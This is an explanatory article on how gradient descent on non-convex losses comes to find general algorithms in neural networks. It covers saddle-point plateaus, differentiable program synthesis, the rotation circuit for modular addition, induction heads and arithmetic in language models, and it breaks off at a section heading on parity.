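# Why gradient descent finds algorithms: sudden capabilities in neural networks and the non-convex optimisation behind them

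## What does it mean for a neural network to learn an algorithm?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A procedure called gradient descent sets them through many small corrections, each meant to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Sometimes the result is a general method, such as a way of adding any two numbers, even though memorising the examples would have fitted them just as well. The method often appears abruptly, after long training without visible progress. Optimisation theory does not guarantee that gradient descent will find such a method, and researchers can only partly explain why it does.

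### Networks, losses and gradient descent

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The multipliers are the network's weights, and large language models have billions of them. The network's output for an input x is f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the weights.

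The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network does on its training examples. One common choice is the average squared difference between the outputs and the right answers. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way, over and over:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Calculating the gradient over all the examples takes a lot of computation, so in practice stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch at each step. One pass through the training examples is an epoch. The starting weights are usually small random numbers. The run's seed is the number that determines these weights and the order of the data.

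Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that experimenters can record every weight, gradient and loss value of a training run. But they argue that training is hard to understand because architecture, data, task and learning rule interact in complicated ways.

Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples held back from training. A network generalises when its test error is low too.

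Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that handles sequences. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Its layers alternate between ordinary neurons, which work on one position at a time, and attention, which moves information between positions. Attention computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i for each position i from that position's numbers. The match between the query at i and the key at j determines a weight a_ij. The weights for each i are positive and sum to one, and position i receives the weighted average Σ_j a_ij v_j. If nearly all the weight falls on one earlier token, attention in effect copies information from that token. Each instance of this mechanism is called an attention head, and each layer has several.

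### Convex and non-convex losses

The shape of the loss determines whether going downhill leads to the lowest point. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The parabola w² is convex. It has one valley, and small downhill steps reach the bottom from any starting point.

The function f(w) = 3w⁴ + 4w³ − 12w² has a valley at w = −2, where its value is −32, and a shallower one at w = 1, where its value is −5. A hump at w = 0 separates them. The shallower valley is a local minimum because every nearby point is higher, though the function is lower near w = −2. Gradient descent with small steps ends in the shallower valley from any start to the right of the hump.

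Training a network with two weights can meet another obstacle, the saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill. About the smallest two-layer network is f(x) = uvx. Training it to return its input unchanged, with the single example x = 1, gives the loss (1 − uv)². This loss is zero at u = v = 1 and at u = v = −1 but equals 1 halfway between them, so it is not convex. The halfway point, u = v = 0, is a saddle point. The gradient there is zero, and moving both weights in the same direction lowers the loss, while moving them in opposite directions raises it. Gradient descent rarely stops at a saddle point for good, but the slopes nearby are tiny. At u = v = 0.01, each is only about −0.02. This causes a loss plateau, a long stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes. Adding a third weight to the chain makes the loss even flatter near the origin. The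 loss (1 − uvw)² has a degenerate saddle there, meaning that the downhill direction appears only in derivatives above second order.

Even this toy network has a non-convex loss, and so do the networks used in practice. Classical theory therefore guarantees little about where training will end.

### Lookup tables and algorithms

Two small tasks recur in research on how networks learn procedures. One is addition modulo p, in which the network receives two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by p, as on a clock with p hours. With p = 113, a common choice, 100 + 50 gives 37. Each number is usually encoded as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the encoding indicates that 51 comes after 50.

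Addition modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. A lookup table could store all the answers, and no test could distinguish it from real addition by its answers alone. But if the training examples cover only 30% of the pairs, a network that has memorised them can only guess at the rest, and will be right about once in 113 times. A network that has learned a procedure for modular addition also gets the unseen pairs right. An algorithmic capability, in this sense, is the ability to solve a task by a general procedure that also works on inputs not seen in training. Good test results show that the network has some such procedure, but not which one. Researchers who examined the inside of networks trained on this task found that some use an unexpected method, adding by means of waves and rotations.

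The other task is sparse parity. The input is a string of n bits, of which k matter, and the label is 1 if the number of ones among those k is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose n = 5 and the relevant positions are the first, third and fourth. The string 10110 has ones in all three, so its label is 1. The string 11010 has ones in two of them, so its label is 0. Changing the second or fifth bit doesn't affect the label, but changing any other bit flips it. The Alignment Forum post *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* writes the rule as a dot product modulo 2, which here means multiplying each bit by the matching entry in the mask (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), adding the results, and taking the remainder after division by 2. Parity is therefore a kind of modular addition in which the learner has to find out which numbers to add.

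A complete lookup table for 50 bits needs about 10¹⁵ rows, while the algorithm needs only the three relevant positions, which are one of 19,600 possible triples. Knowing two of the positions doesn't help, because a rule that ignores the third is right half the time, the same as guessing. Proofs that parity is hard for gradient descent and similar methods are based on this fact.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

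Writers on neural networks call a capability emergent for at least three reasons: it appeared abruptly during training, it appeared abruptly as models grew larger, or the developers had not intended it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found the second and third uses in the literature on language models. As an example of the second, they cite a three-digit addition test on which a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Those three scores cannot show how sudden the change was, because the largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the next largest.

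A capability can have any of these properties without the others. A small network may learn modular addition abruptly during training, but its developers intended it to learn this, and no comparison of model sizes is involved. A language model might improve steadily at analogies, even though nobody set out to teach it that skill. The three addition scores come from finished models, so we cannot tell from them whether any of the models learned to add suddenly or gradually.

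Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for successful performance together with a new and simpler internal description of the problem, whether or not the change was abrupt. This is close to what interests people who look for algorithms inside networks, but it is hard to establish. More commonly, emergence means the appearance of a capability that was absent earlier in training or in smaller models. That usage is workable as long as the writer specifies which of the two comparisons is meant.

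### Searching for programs by going downhill

Gradient descent cannot search ordinary programs directly because their instructions are discrete, so there is no slope to follow between "add" and another instruction. Differentiable interpreters relax this discrete choice by giving each slot in the program a probability for every possible instruction. The interpreter computes with the resulting blend, and gradient descent adjusts the probabilities. If training succeeds, each slot settles on a single instruction.

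Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) gave this idea a fair test in *TerpreT*. The paper introduces a language, also called TerpreT, for describing a programming problem once and then passing it to either gradient descent or conventional solvers. The researchers set twelve tasks on four simple kinds of machine, with 5 to 16 input-output examples per task. On most tasks, gradient descent had 2,400 runs (20 random starts at each of 120 tuning settings). Sketch, a conventional solver that fills the gaps in a partly written program, had one run per task.

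| Task | Gradient descent, success over all runs | Gradient descent, success at the best setting | Sketch, time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine: invert | 51% | 100% | 3.1 s |
| Turing machine: prepend zero | 37% | 100% | 2.6 s |
| Turing machine: binary decrement | 2% | 25% | 3.3 s |
| Basic Block: access | 1.1% | 50% | 4.3 s |
| Basic Block: decrement | 0.04% | 5% | 559 s |
| Assembly: access | 16% | 90% | 3.8 s |
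| The six other tasks | 0% | 0% | 2.7 s to 5,493 s |

Later work sometimes reduces these results to one number. Sheneman (2026), in *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere*, for example, reports that about 2% of random restarts converged in TerpreT. In the original paper, that figure is the average over all tuning settings for a single task, binary decrement. It is fair to say that training usually gets stuck, but 2% is a poor summary because success rates varied widely between tasks. Two tasks succeeded in a third to a half of all runs, and six never succeeded. Five times as much training on two of those six, both logic circuits, produced one success in 2,400 runs on the first and three on the second.

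Gaunt and colleagues also built a small problem, the parity chain, to see how the search gets stuck. Despite the name, it is a different problem from sparse parity. K unknown bits stand in a ring, the first is fixed at 0, and every pair of neighbours must be equal, so the answer is all zeros. The relaxation replaces each unknown bit with a probability μ that it is 1. Suppose a run has settled on zeros along one stretch and ones along the next, with an undecided bit on the border. No real bit could equal both neighbours, but the relaxation treats the two comparisons as independent. The bit matches the first neighbour with probability 1 − μ and the second with probability μ, and gradient descent raises the product μ(1 − μ). That product is highest at μ = ½, so the bit stays undecided. An undecided bit gives its neighbours no gradient, because they match it half the time whatever their values,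 so the whole ring stays stuck at a wrong answer.

The number of these wrong stopping points is at least 2^((K−1)/2), so it grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Without tuning, gradient descent solved every chain of 4 bits, 53% of those with 8, 14% of those with 16 and none with 32 or more. At length 128, no tuning setting worked. This failure became known as the TerpreT problem, and Lu's blog post *Solving the TerpreT problem* (2020) offered a simple remedy for the parity chain in particular. That remedy does not resolve the other failures, and Feser, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016) had already observed in *Differentiable Functional Program Interpreters* that such systems could at that time solve only very simple problems.

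Results a decade later are similar, though they show more clearly where the difficulty lies. Sheneman compiled an interpreter for the programming language Scheme into a differentiable form. In one experiment, the task was to identify two operations, each from a list of eight, plus one constant. Gradient descent on a continuous relaxation of the choice of operations found the right pair in 26 of 240 restarts, or 10.8%. An evolutionary search succeeded 82.9% of the time and a single random draw 2.1%. Trying all 64 combinations always worked, and took 0.012 seconds per restart, compared with 689 seconds for gradient descent.

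When Sheneman fixed the program and left only its constants to learn, gradient descent succeeded in all 60 runs of the first experiment, helped by starting from disturbed versions of the correct constants. Gradient descent can also fail to fit constants. When one constant was the frequency of a sine wave, descent from a single starting point settled on a wrong frequency in all three attempts, and only a method with several starting points recovered the correct one. Still, gradient descent is much better at fitting constants than at choosing operations. *Differentiate the Evaluator, Not the Program*, a 2026 paper, bases a design rule on this difference. It describes an interpreter that keeps all control flow discrete and takes gradients only of the numerical values.

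*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) is one serious counter-case. In it, a network learns its own vocabulary of basic operations and produces an initial program in that vocabulary, which gradient descent then refines. The paper reports better results than several neural alternatives on tasks that require new combinations of known parts. A plausible reason is that the language adapts to the search during training, whereas TerpreT's instruction sets were written for human programmers.

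Ordinary neural networks have no slots for instructions and no interpreter, and nobody designed them to hold programs. Yet on modular addition and sparse parity, they often learn a procedure that works on unseen inputs. Simon and colleagues make the general point that neural networks optimise and generalise better than classical theory can guarantee or explain. Networks and TerpreT are not directly comparable, since a network typically trains on thousands of examples where TerpreT had a handful, and may store its procedure in any form, but the gap in results is still wide enough to need explaining.

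In the TerpreT experiments, Gaunt and colleagues used gradient descent to build a NAND gate, a basic logic circuit. It succeeded from 36% of random starts with just enough parts, and from 60% with one extra gate and one extra wire. Extra parts also helped with a larger circuit, whereas a bigger problem generally means a longer search for conventional solvers. Ordinary networks have many spare weights, which may help training in the same way. But spare weights also leave ample room for a lookup table, so they can at best explain why training fits the examples, not why the fit should take the form of an algorithm.

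Three questions follow. Why does gradient descent on a non-convex loss find a general procedure, and why does it often do so only after long training? How much of the result comes from the training data and the architecture, and how much from gradient descent itself? Can we predict, from a smaller model or an earlier stage of training, which procedure will appear and when?

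## Which algorithms have been found inside trained networks?

To find out which algorithm a network has learned, researchers study its weights and the intermediate values it computes. A circuit is a set of weights that together carry out an identifiable computation. The circuit for modular addition is among the best understood.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo p = 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. It became accurate on the other pairs only long after it had fitted the training pairs. The procedure they found inside it places the numbers 0 to 112 on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, where the frequency k is the number of times the sequence goes round the circle. The network adds two numbers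 by adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the same point, so taking the remainder needs no separate step.

The network holds a list of numbers for each input symbol, and training fills these lists with values of cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p. Attention and the layer of neurons then combine the values for a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

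sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These identities need products. Attention can supply them because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the inputs. The output layer then gives every possible answer c the score

Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Each term equals 1 for the right answer and less for all others.

For example, if p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the right answer is 2. With k = 1, consecutive numbers are a seventh of a turn apart. The two angles add up to nine sevenths of a turn, which is the same position as two sevenths.

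| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 1 and 2 | Score with k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 (right) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer already scores highest, but its neighbours on the circle score almost as high. Adding a second frequency widens the lead from 0.38 to 1.60 because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are further apart on the other.

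With p = 113 the problem is much worse. Any single frequency gives a lead of only 0.0015, since every circle has some number right beside the answer. The loss falls as the network becomes more confident in the right answer, but with so small a lead the network would have to multiply its scores by thousands to become confident. Combining several frequencies gives the same confidence with smaller weights. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel when added. The main network of Nanda and colleagues used five of the 56 distinct frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Four networks with other seeds used the same method with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from seed to seed.

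In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler network without attention, with p = 23 and 512 neurons. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. A neuron in this network receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is the neuron's own starting angle. In the paper's theoretical version, the neurons square this sum, which gives the desired wave in a + b along with several unwanted ones. Neurons that share a frequency have evenly spread starting angles, so most of the unwanted waves cancel when the output layer adds up the neurons. He, Wang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. The remaining signal is proportional to (1 + cos(w(a − b))) · cos(w(a + b − c)). The first factor is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, so a single frequency would give almost no signal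 for those pairs, which is another reason to have many frequencies.

The same arithmetic can arise in a network that draws its answers. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to draw the sum of two pictured letters modulo 23, with A to W standing for 0 to 22. When each letter always had the same picture, the model used four frequencies. Attention carried separate waves for the two inputs, and the next stage contained their products, with the signs that the identities require. With 256 pictures per letter, the model did the arithmetic first, then refined the drawing. The researchers located the switch from arithmetic to drawing by inserting a wrong letter at different noise levels and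 checking whether the model could still correct it. They leave open whether these findings carry over to tasks other than modular addition.

### Copying from context

Researchers chose to study modular addition because it is simple, but they found induction heads in models trained to predict text. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Suppose a text mentions Vera Quist, a name that never occurred in training, and later the word "Vera" appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers produce "Quist" as the next word.

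The first is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before it. At "Quist" it copies information about "Vera" into the numbers that represent "Quist". In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Vera" and compares it with keys that encode each position's predecessor. The match is at "Quist", so nearly all the attention weight goes there. The value at that position encodes "Quist", so the head's output raises the score of "Quist" as the next token.

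None of these steps depends on what the two tokens are, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where a memorised table of word pairs would be useless. The circuit normally needs two layers, because each token's key must already contain information about the token before it. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, shows signs of a different circuit with the same effect. The earlier head in that circuit copies the position of the first "Vera", and the later head shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

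Such a circuit's weights can be quite simple. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that when a modified two-layer transformer is trained on a minimal copying task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the induction head.

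In larger models, some of these heads also match text that is similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues found one that copies random tokens but also, when the same sentence appears in English, French and German, attends to the words in the earlier languages that correspond to the next word. They suspect that heads of this kind account for most in-context learning, which they define as the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. However, they could not work out the circuits of these more abstract heads.

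### Testing a proposed circuit

A description can fit a network closely and still be wrong about how it works. Five waves account for 95% of the variation in the 1.4 million output scores of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, but that fit alone does not show that the network computes with those waves. Probes have a similar limit. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the answer, from a network's internal numbers. If it succeeds, the information is there, but later layers may not use it. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows that language models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in the structure that makes those representations usable.

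Ablation tests whether a part is necessary by removing it or replacing its output with an average. In the modular addition network, removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing any other did no harm. Such comparisons are essential because damage almost anywhere might hurt a network. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences. A model of 3 billion weights did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of random heads had little effect. Ablation can also underrate a part. Olsson and colleagues warn that if two heads do similar work, removing one may change little.

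In activation patching, researchers run the network on two prompts and copy an internal value from the first run into the second. If the second answer changes to match the first, the value carries information that the answer depends on. Patching doesn't show what later layers do with that information.

The most demanding test is to rebuild part of the computation by hand. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of their network's 512 neurons with short formulas in sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. A stricter replacement, which kept only the waves in a + b at the five frequencies, reduced the loss by 77%, so the formulas had left out mostly noise. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) combines rebuilding with ablation in networks trained on modular addition and subtraction. The networks performed as well with only five wave components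 plus an average, and could not do the task without those components.

Researchers can also run a circuit on its own. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a transformer that adds numbers given directly or as variables. The researchers used probes to identify the part that does the addition, then tested it in isolation. The evidence suggests that the transformer uses this part for both kinds of sum, much as a program calls one subroutine from several places.

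A proposed mechanism may also predict the effect of changing the architecture. If induction heads need a second layer only to get the preceding token into the keys, then a one-layer model should be able to form them once its keys can include that token directly. Olsson and colleagues built such models and found that they gained the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. For the largest models in the study, which were not ablated, the evidence is mainly correlational.

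### How language models add

Language models learn addition from text that wasn't designed to teach it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% right and the others about 80%. In all three models, the internal representation of a number is close to a helix, which combines a straight line with circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of period 10 encodes the last digit. All four circles repeat after 100, so only the straight part can distinguish 50 from 150.

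In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, which later layers turn into an answer. This resembles the small transformers' rotation method, now known as the Clock algorithm.

The main evidence comes from patching. Copying in the full internal representation of *a* raised the score of the right answer by up to 8.34. A fitted helix with nine components raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the model multiplies sines and cosines. That step would distinguish the Clock algorithm from other ways of getting from two helices to a third.

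Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had instead concluded that language models neither memorise arithmetic nor use a robust algorithm, but rely on a "bag of heuristics". They studied four models, two of which, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, were also in the later study. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for nearly all its arithmetic. They classified 91% of these neurons as heuristics, each of which responds to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of all answers between 150 and 180. If another raised the scores of answers ending in 8, the two together would favour 158, 168 and 178, and further heuristics could separate those. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic cut accuracy on the sums to which it applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on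 other sums fell less.

These two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 responds to a wave of period 10, and the important neurons in GPT-J mostly follow periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Combining many partial rules that each narrow down the answer also works much like combining several frequencies that each rule out different wrong answers. The accounts differ mainly on whether the model first computes a single representation of a + b and then reads the answer from it. The evidence that it does is good for GPT-J but weaker for Llama, the model Nikankin and colleagues focused on. More recently, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) points to some shared machinery in Llama-3.1-8B, identifying 28 neurons in layer 18 that use waves to compute sums. However, changing the model's answers through these waves required amplifying the intervention tenfold,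 so the waves may be only part of the computation.

Either account may not hold for other models. The models studied all treat a number such as 226 as one token, while a model that receives the digits separately has to combine them somehow. *Convergent Evolution* reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, how numbers are split into tokens determines whether wave structure appears.

### Rival readings and easy tasks

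Researchers can only recognise an algorithm if they have some idea of what to look for. For modular addition, they could draw on the well-developed mathematics of waves. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other groups, which are sets with an operation that obeys some of the same rules as addition, such as shuffles of a pack of cards done one after another. Ordinary sines and cosines are specific to modular addition, so researchers have to propose a substitute for other groups, and more than one proposal may fit the same weights. Even for modular addition, some small transformers use a variant called the Pizza algorithm, which researchers could mistake for the Clock if they looked at the weights only briefly. Rebuilding and ablation can rule out some interpretations, but they can only show that the remaining one is better than the alternatives researchers thought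 to test.

The tasks were also not chosen at random. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that other modular operations are harder to analyse exactly, because not all of them have a known analytical solution. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyse one small network. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the categories in their language-model study were human inventions, and the 9% of neurons that fitted none of them showed no clear pattern.

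This is a serious objection to any claim about how common such algorithms are in trained networks, which nobody has reliably estimated, but a weak one to the claim that gradient descent can produce them. Nobody designed the small transformer to add by rotation, and the periodic structure in its weights surprised the people who found it.

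## Do bad local minima stop gradient descent?

Most of the evidence now suggests that the main obstacle to training large networks is the flat regions around saddle points. Researchers long expected it to be bad local minima, which lie far above the lowest point of the loss. Such minima exist, and small networks can get stuck in them.

### From local minima to saddle points

A local minimum is spurious if the network could reach a lower loss with different weights. In 1992 Blum and Rivest proved that training even a very simple network is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to succeed on every instance. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, writes that such worries helped shrink the field, because many researchers preferred models with convex losses. But the proof is about the worst instances and doesn't show how hard typical ones are.

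In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) argued that intuition from low-dimensional landscapes is misleading. At a point where the gradient is zero, the loss may curve up or down in each direction, and the point is a local minimum only if the loss curves up in all of them. If a coin toss decided the curvature in each direction, one such point in four would be a local minimum in a network with two weights, but only about one in 10³⁰ in a network with a hundred. Real curvatures are not independent, but Bray and Dean had derived a similar result for random functions of many variables. They also found that zero-gradient points with a higher loss curve down in a larger share of directions. The few local minima should therefore have a loss close to the lowest possible.

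A network's loss is not a random function, so Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on a small network trained on shrunken images of digits and objects. Because gradient descent moves away from saddle points, they searched for them with Newton's method, which also uses curvature and can converge on saddles. Of the points they found, those with higher loss had more downhill directions, as predicted. Many other directions had almost no curvature, so the saddle points are surrounded by plateaus. There, gradient descent can slow down so much that it appears to have reached a local minimum. This evidence is qualitative and comes from a tiny network, and it cannot rule out bad minima elsewhere.

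### Linear networks and very wide networks

Researchers can prove results for networks simpler than the ones people use. A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear function between them, so its output is the input multiplied by a series of matrices, W_(H+1)⋯W₂W₁x. It can compute only linear functions, but its loss is not convex in the weights, as with the two-weight network uvx.

Kawaguchi proved that, with squared error, every local minimum of a deep linear network is a global minimum, and every other point with zero gradient is a saddle point. This holds for any depth and any layer widths, provided the network has no more outputs than inputs and the data meet some mild conditions. For example, no input feature can be a linear combination of the others. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result on minima to any convex differentiable loss, under further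 conditions.

Depth does change the saddle points. With one hidden layer, the loss at every saddle point curves downwards in some direction, but with two or more, some saddle points have no such direction, for example the origin for the loss (1 − uvw)². Kawaguchi also extended his theorem to networks of ReLUs (neurons that replace negative values with zero), but only by assuming that whether a neuron is active doesn't depend on the input, which removes what makes these networks nonlinear.

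Other proofs cover networks that compute nonlinear functions but are extremely wide. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. If the layer is wide enough and no two inputs are parallel, gradient descent from random weights brings the squared training error to zero, and the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. The proof relies on the weights staying close to where they started. When many neurons contribute to the output, tiny changes in each add up to a large change in the total, so the network can fit the examples while each neuron's weights hardly change. Over such a short distance, the loss behaves much like a convex one.

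If the neurons hardly change, the features they compute hardly change either. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) calls this the lazy regime, in which training only reweights the features that the network had at initialisation. The opposite is feature learning, in which the network's internal representation changes. The transformer that learned to add by rotation clearly learned features, because its representations of numbers started out random and turned into waves.

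*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends the convergence proofs to deep networks, but acknowledges that the required widths are still very large and that the proofs cover only the training loss. The conditions in the theorem by Du and colleagues concern the width and the inputs, so the guarantee holds even for random labels, which a network can only memorise.

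### Small networks can get stuck

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that ordinary small networks have no such guarantee. They took as the target the output of a network with k ReLUs,

Σ max(0, v_i · x)

where the vectors v_i are perpendicular and have length 1. A second network of the same form, with n neurons, had to reproduce it. The inputs came from a normal distribution and the loss was an average over the whole distribution, so a shortage of data could not be the problem. When n = k, the second network can match the target perfectly. Even so, spurious minima exist for every k from 6 to 20.

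The proof starts from failed training runs. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until it had almost stopped at a point where the loss was clearly above zero. They used high-precision arithmetic to verify that the slope there was small enough, and the upward curvature strong enough, to guarantee a true local minimum very close by.

They also ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of sizes. With n = k, the chance of getting stuck rose with the size of the network. One extra neuron made getting stuck much rarer, although the proof shows that spurious minima still exist for some pairs, such as k = 8 and n = 9. With two or more extra neurons, no run got stuck at any size up to 20. Spare parts also helped in the TerpreT experiments, but experiments with 20 neurons cannot establish that spare weights are the reason much larger networks avoid getting stuck.

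Missing the lowest minimum may not matter. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) trained four types of small network on handwritten digits, using both SGD and a quasi-Newton method, which estimates curvature. The quasi-Newton method found deeper minima that SGD did not reach, but those solutions generalised less well to new digits.

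The valleys may also be less separate than they look in two-dimensional pictures. Low-loss paths through weight space can connect trained networks, which is called mode connectivity. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) argues that the common theoretical explanations do not account for it.

### Flat saddles and learning in steps

The loss ½(1 − w₁w₂⋯w_k)² shows how flat a saddle point can be. It belongs to a chain of k weights that should multiply to 1, and it has a saddle point where all of them are zero. The slope for w₁ is

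−(1 − w₁w₂⋯w_k) · w₂w₃⋯w_k

which contains the product of all the other weights. If every weight is 0.1, this product is 0.01 for k = 3 but 0.000000001 for k = 10. No weight can do much until the others have grown. The table shows how long gradient descent takes to bring every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Weights in the chain | Size of each slope at the start | Steps until every weight reaches 0.5 |
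|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.099 | about 20 |
| 3 | 0.01 | about 80 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | about 3,300 |
| 10 | 0.000000001 | about 125 million |

Near the saddle point, the weights grow exponentially in the chain of two but not in the longer chains. Starting from 0.05 instead of 0.1 therefore adds only about seven steps with two weights, but makes the wait about 256 times as long with ten. None of these losses has a spurious local minimum, yet a training run of a million steps on the longest chain would seem to have failed.

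A network with several things to learn can pass near one saddle point after another. One example is the loss ½(3 − ab)² + ½(1 − cd)², with all four weights starting at 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01. The loss starts near 5. The product ab grows faster because its target is larger, and it reaches half its target after about 170 steps. The loss then settles near 0.5, since cd is still almost zero. The weights are now near a second saddle point, where ab = 3 and c = d = 0. The product cd reaches half its target only after about 460 steps, and the loss then drops to zero. The loss curve has two plateaus and two sudden drops, although gradient descent follows the same rule throughout.

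According to Dauphin and colleagues, Saxe and colleagues found plateaus and abrupt transitions of this kind in deep linear networks. If their starting weights are small, these networks learn the components of their target one at a time, largest first. A related plateau occurs when a nonlinear network learns to imitate another network. Saad and Solla found in 1995 that the learning network's hidden neurons may all compute nearly the same function at first, and that the error falls when they begin to specialise.

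In a deep linear network, however, each component is useful without the others. An induction head, by contrast, has nothing to match until an earlier head has copied information about the preceding token. To study this kind of dependence, theorists need a model that can represent it.

### Tree tensor networks

In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) looked for a model simple enough for exact proofs but still able to represent tasks that gradient descent cannot learn efficiently. Deep linear networks cannot represent such tasks. Kernel methods, which the very wide networks resemble, compare each new input with the training examples, so evaluating the finished model takes about as much work as learning it. If a task takes them impossibly long to learn, it also takes them impossibly long to compute, so it is unsurprising that the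 task is hard to learn.

Furman and colleagues chose the tree tensor network. Inputs enter at the edges of a tree, and each node combines the lists of numbers it receives into one list, which it passes towards the root. The combination is multilinear, which means it is linear in each incoming list when the others are fixed, as xy is linear in x for a fixed y. The trainable weights are the coefficients of these combinations. The bond dimension of a connection is the length of the list that passes along it. If the tree is a chain, the model is a deep linear network.

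These networks can carry out logic. Let the list (1, 0) stand for the bit 0 and (0, 1) for the bit 1. A node that receives (a₀, a₁) and (b₀, b₁) can then act as either of these gates:

AND: (a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀, a₁b₁)

XOR: (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, a₀b₁ + a₁b₀)

For the bits 1 and 0, the XOR node receives (0, 1) and (1, 0) and returns (0, 1), which stands for 1. A tree of such gates, with bond dimension 2, can compute any Boolean formula that uses each variable at most once, such as (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄). A binary tree with XOR at each of its n − 1 nodes computes the parity of n bits. Replacing some of the XORs with gates that ignore one input gives the parity of any chosen subset. An SQ lower bound, which the next section explains, shows that gradient descent cannot learn this whole class of parities in a number of steps polynomial in n.

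### No bad minima, even for parity

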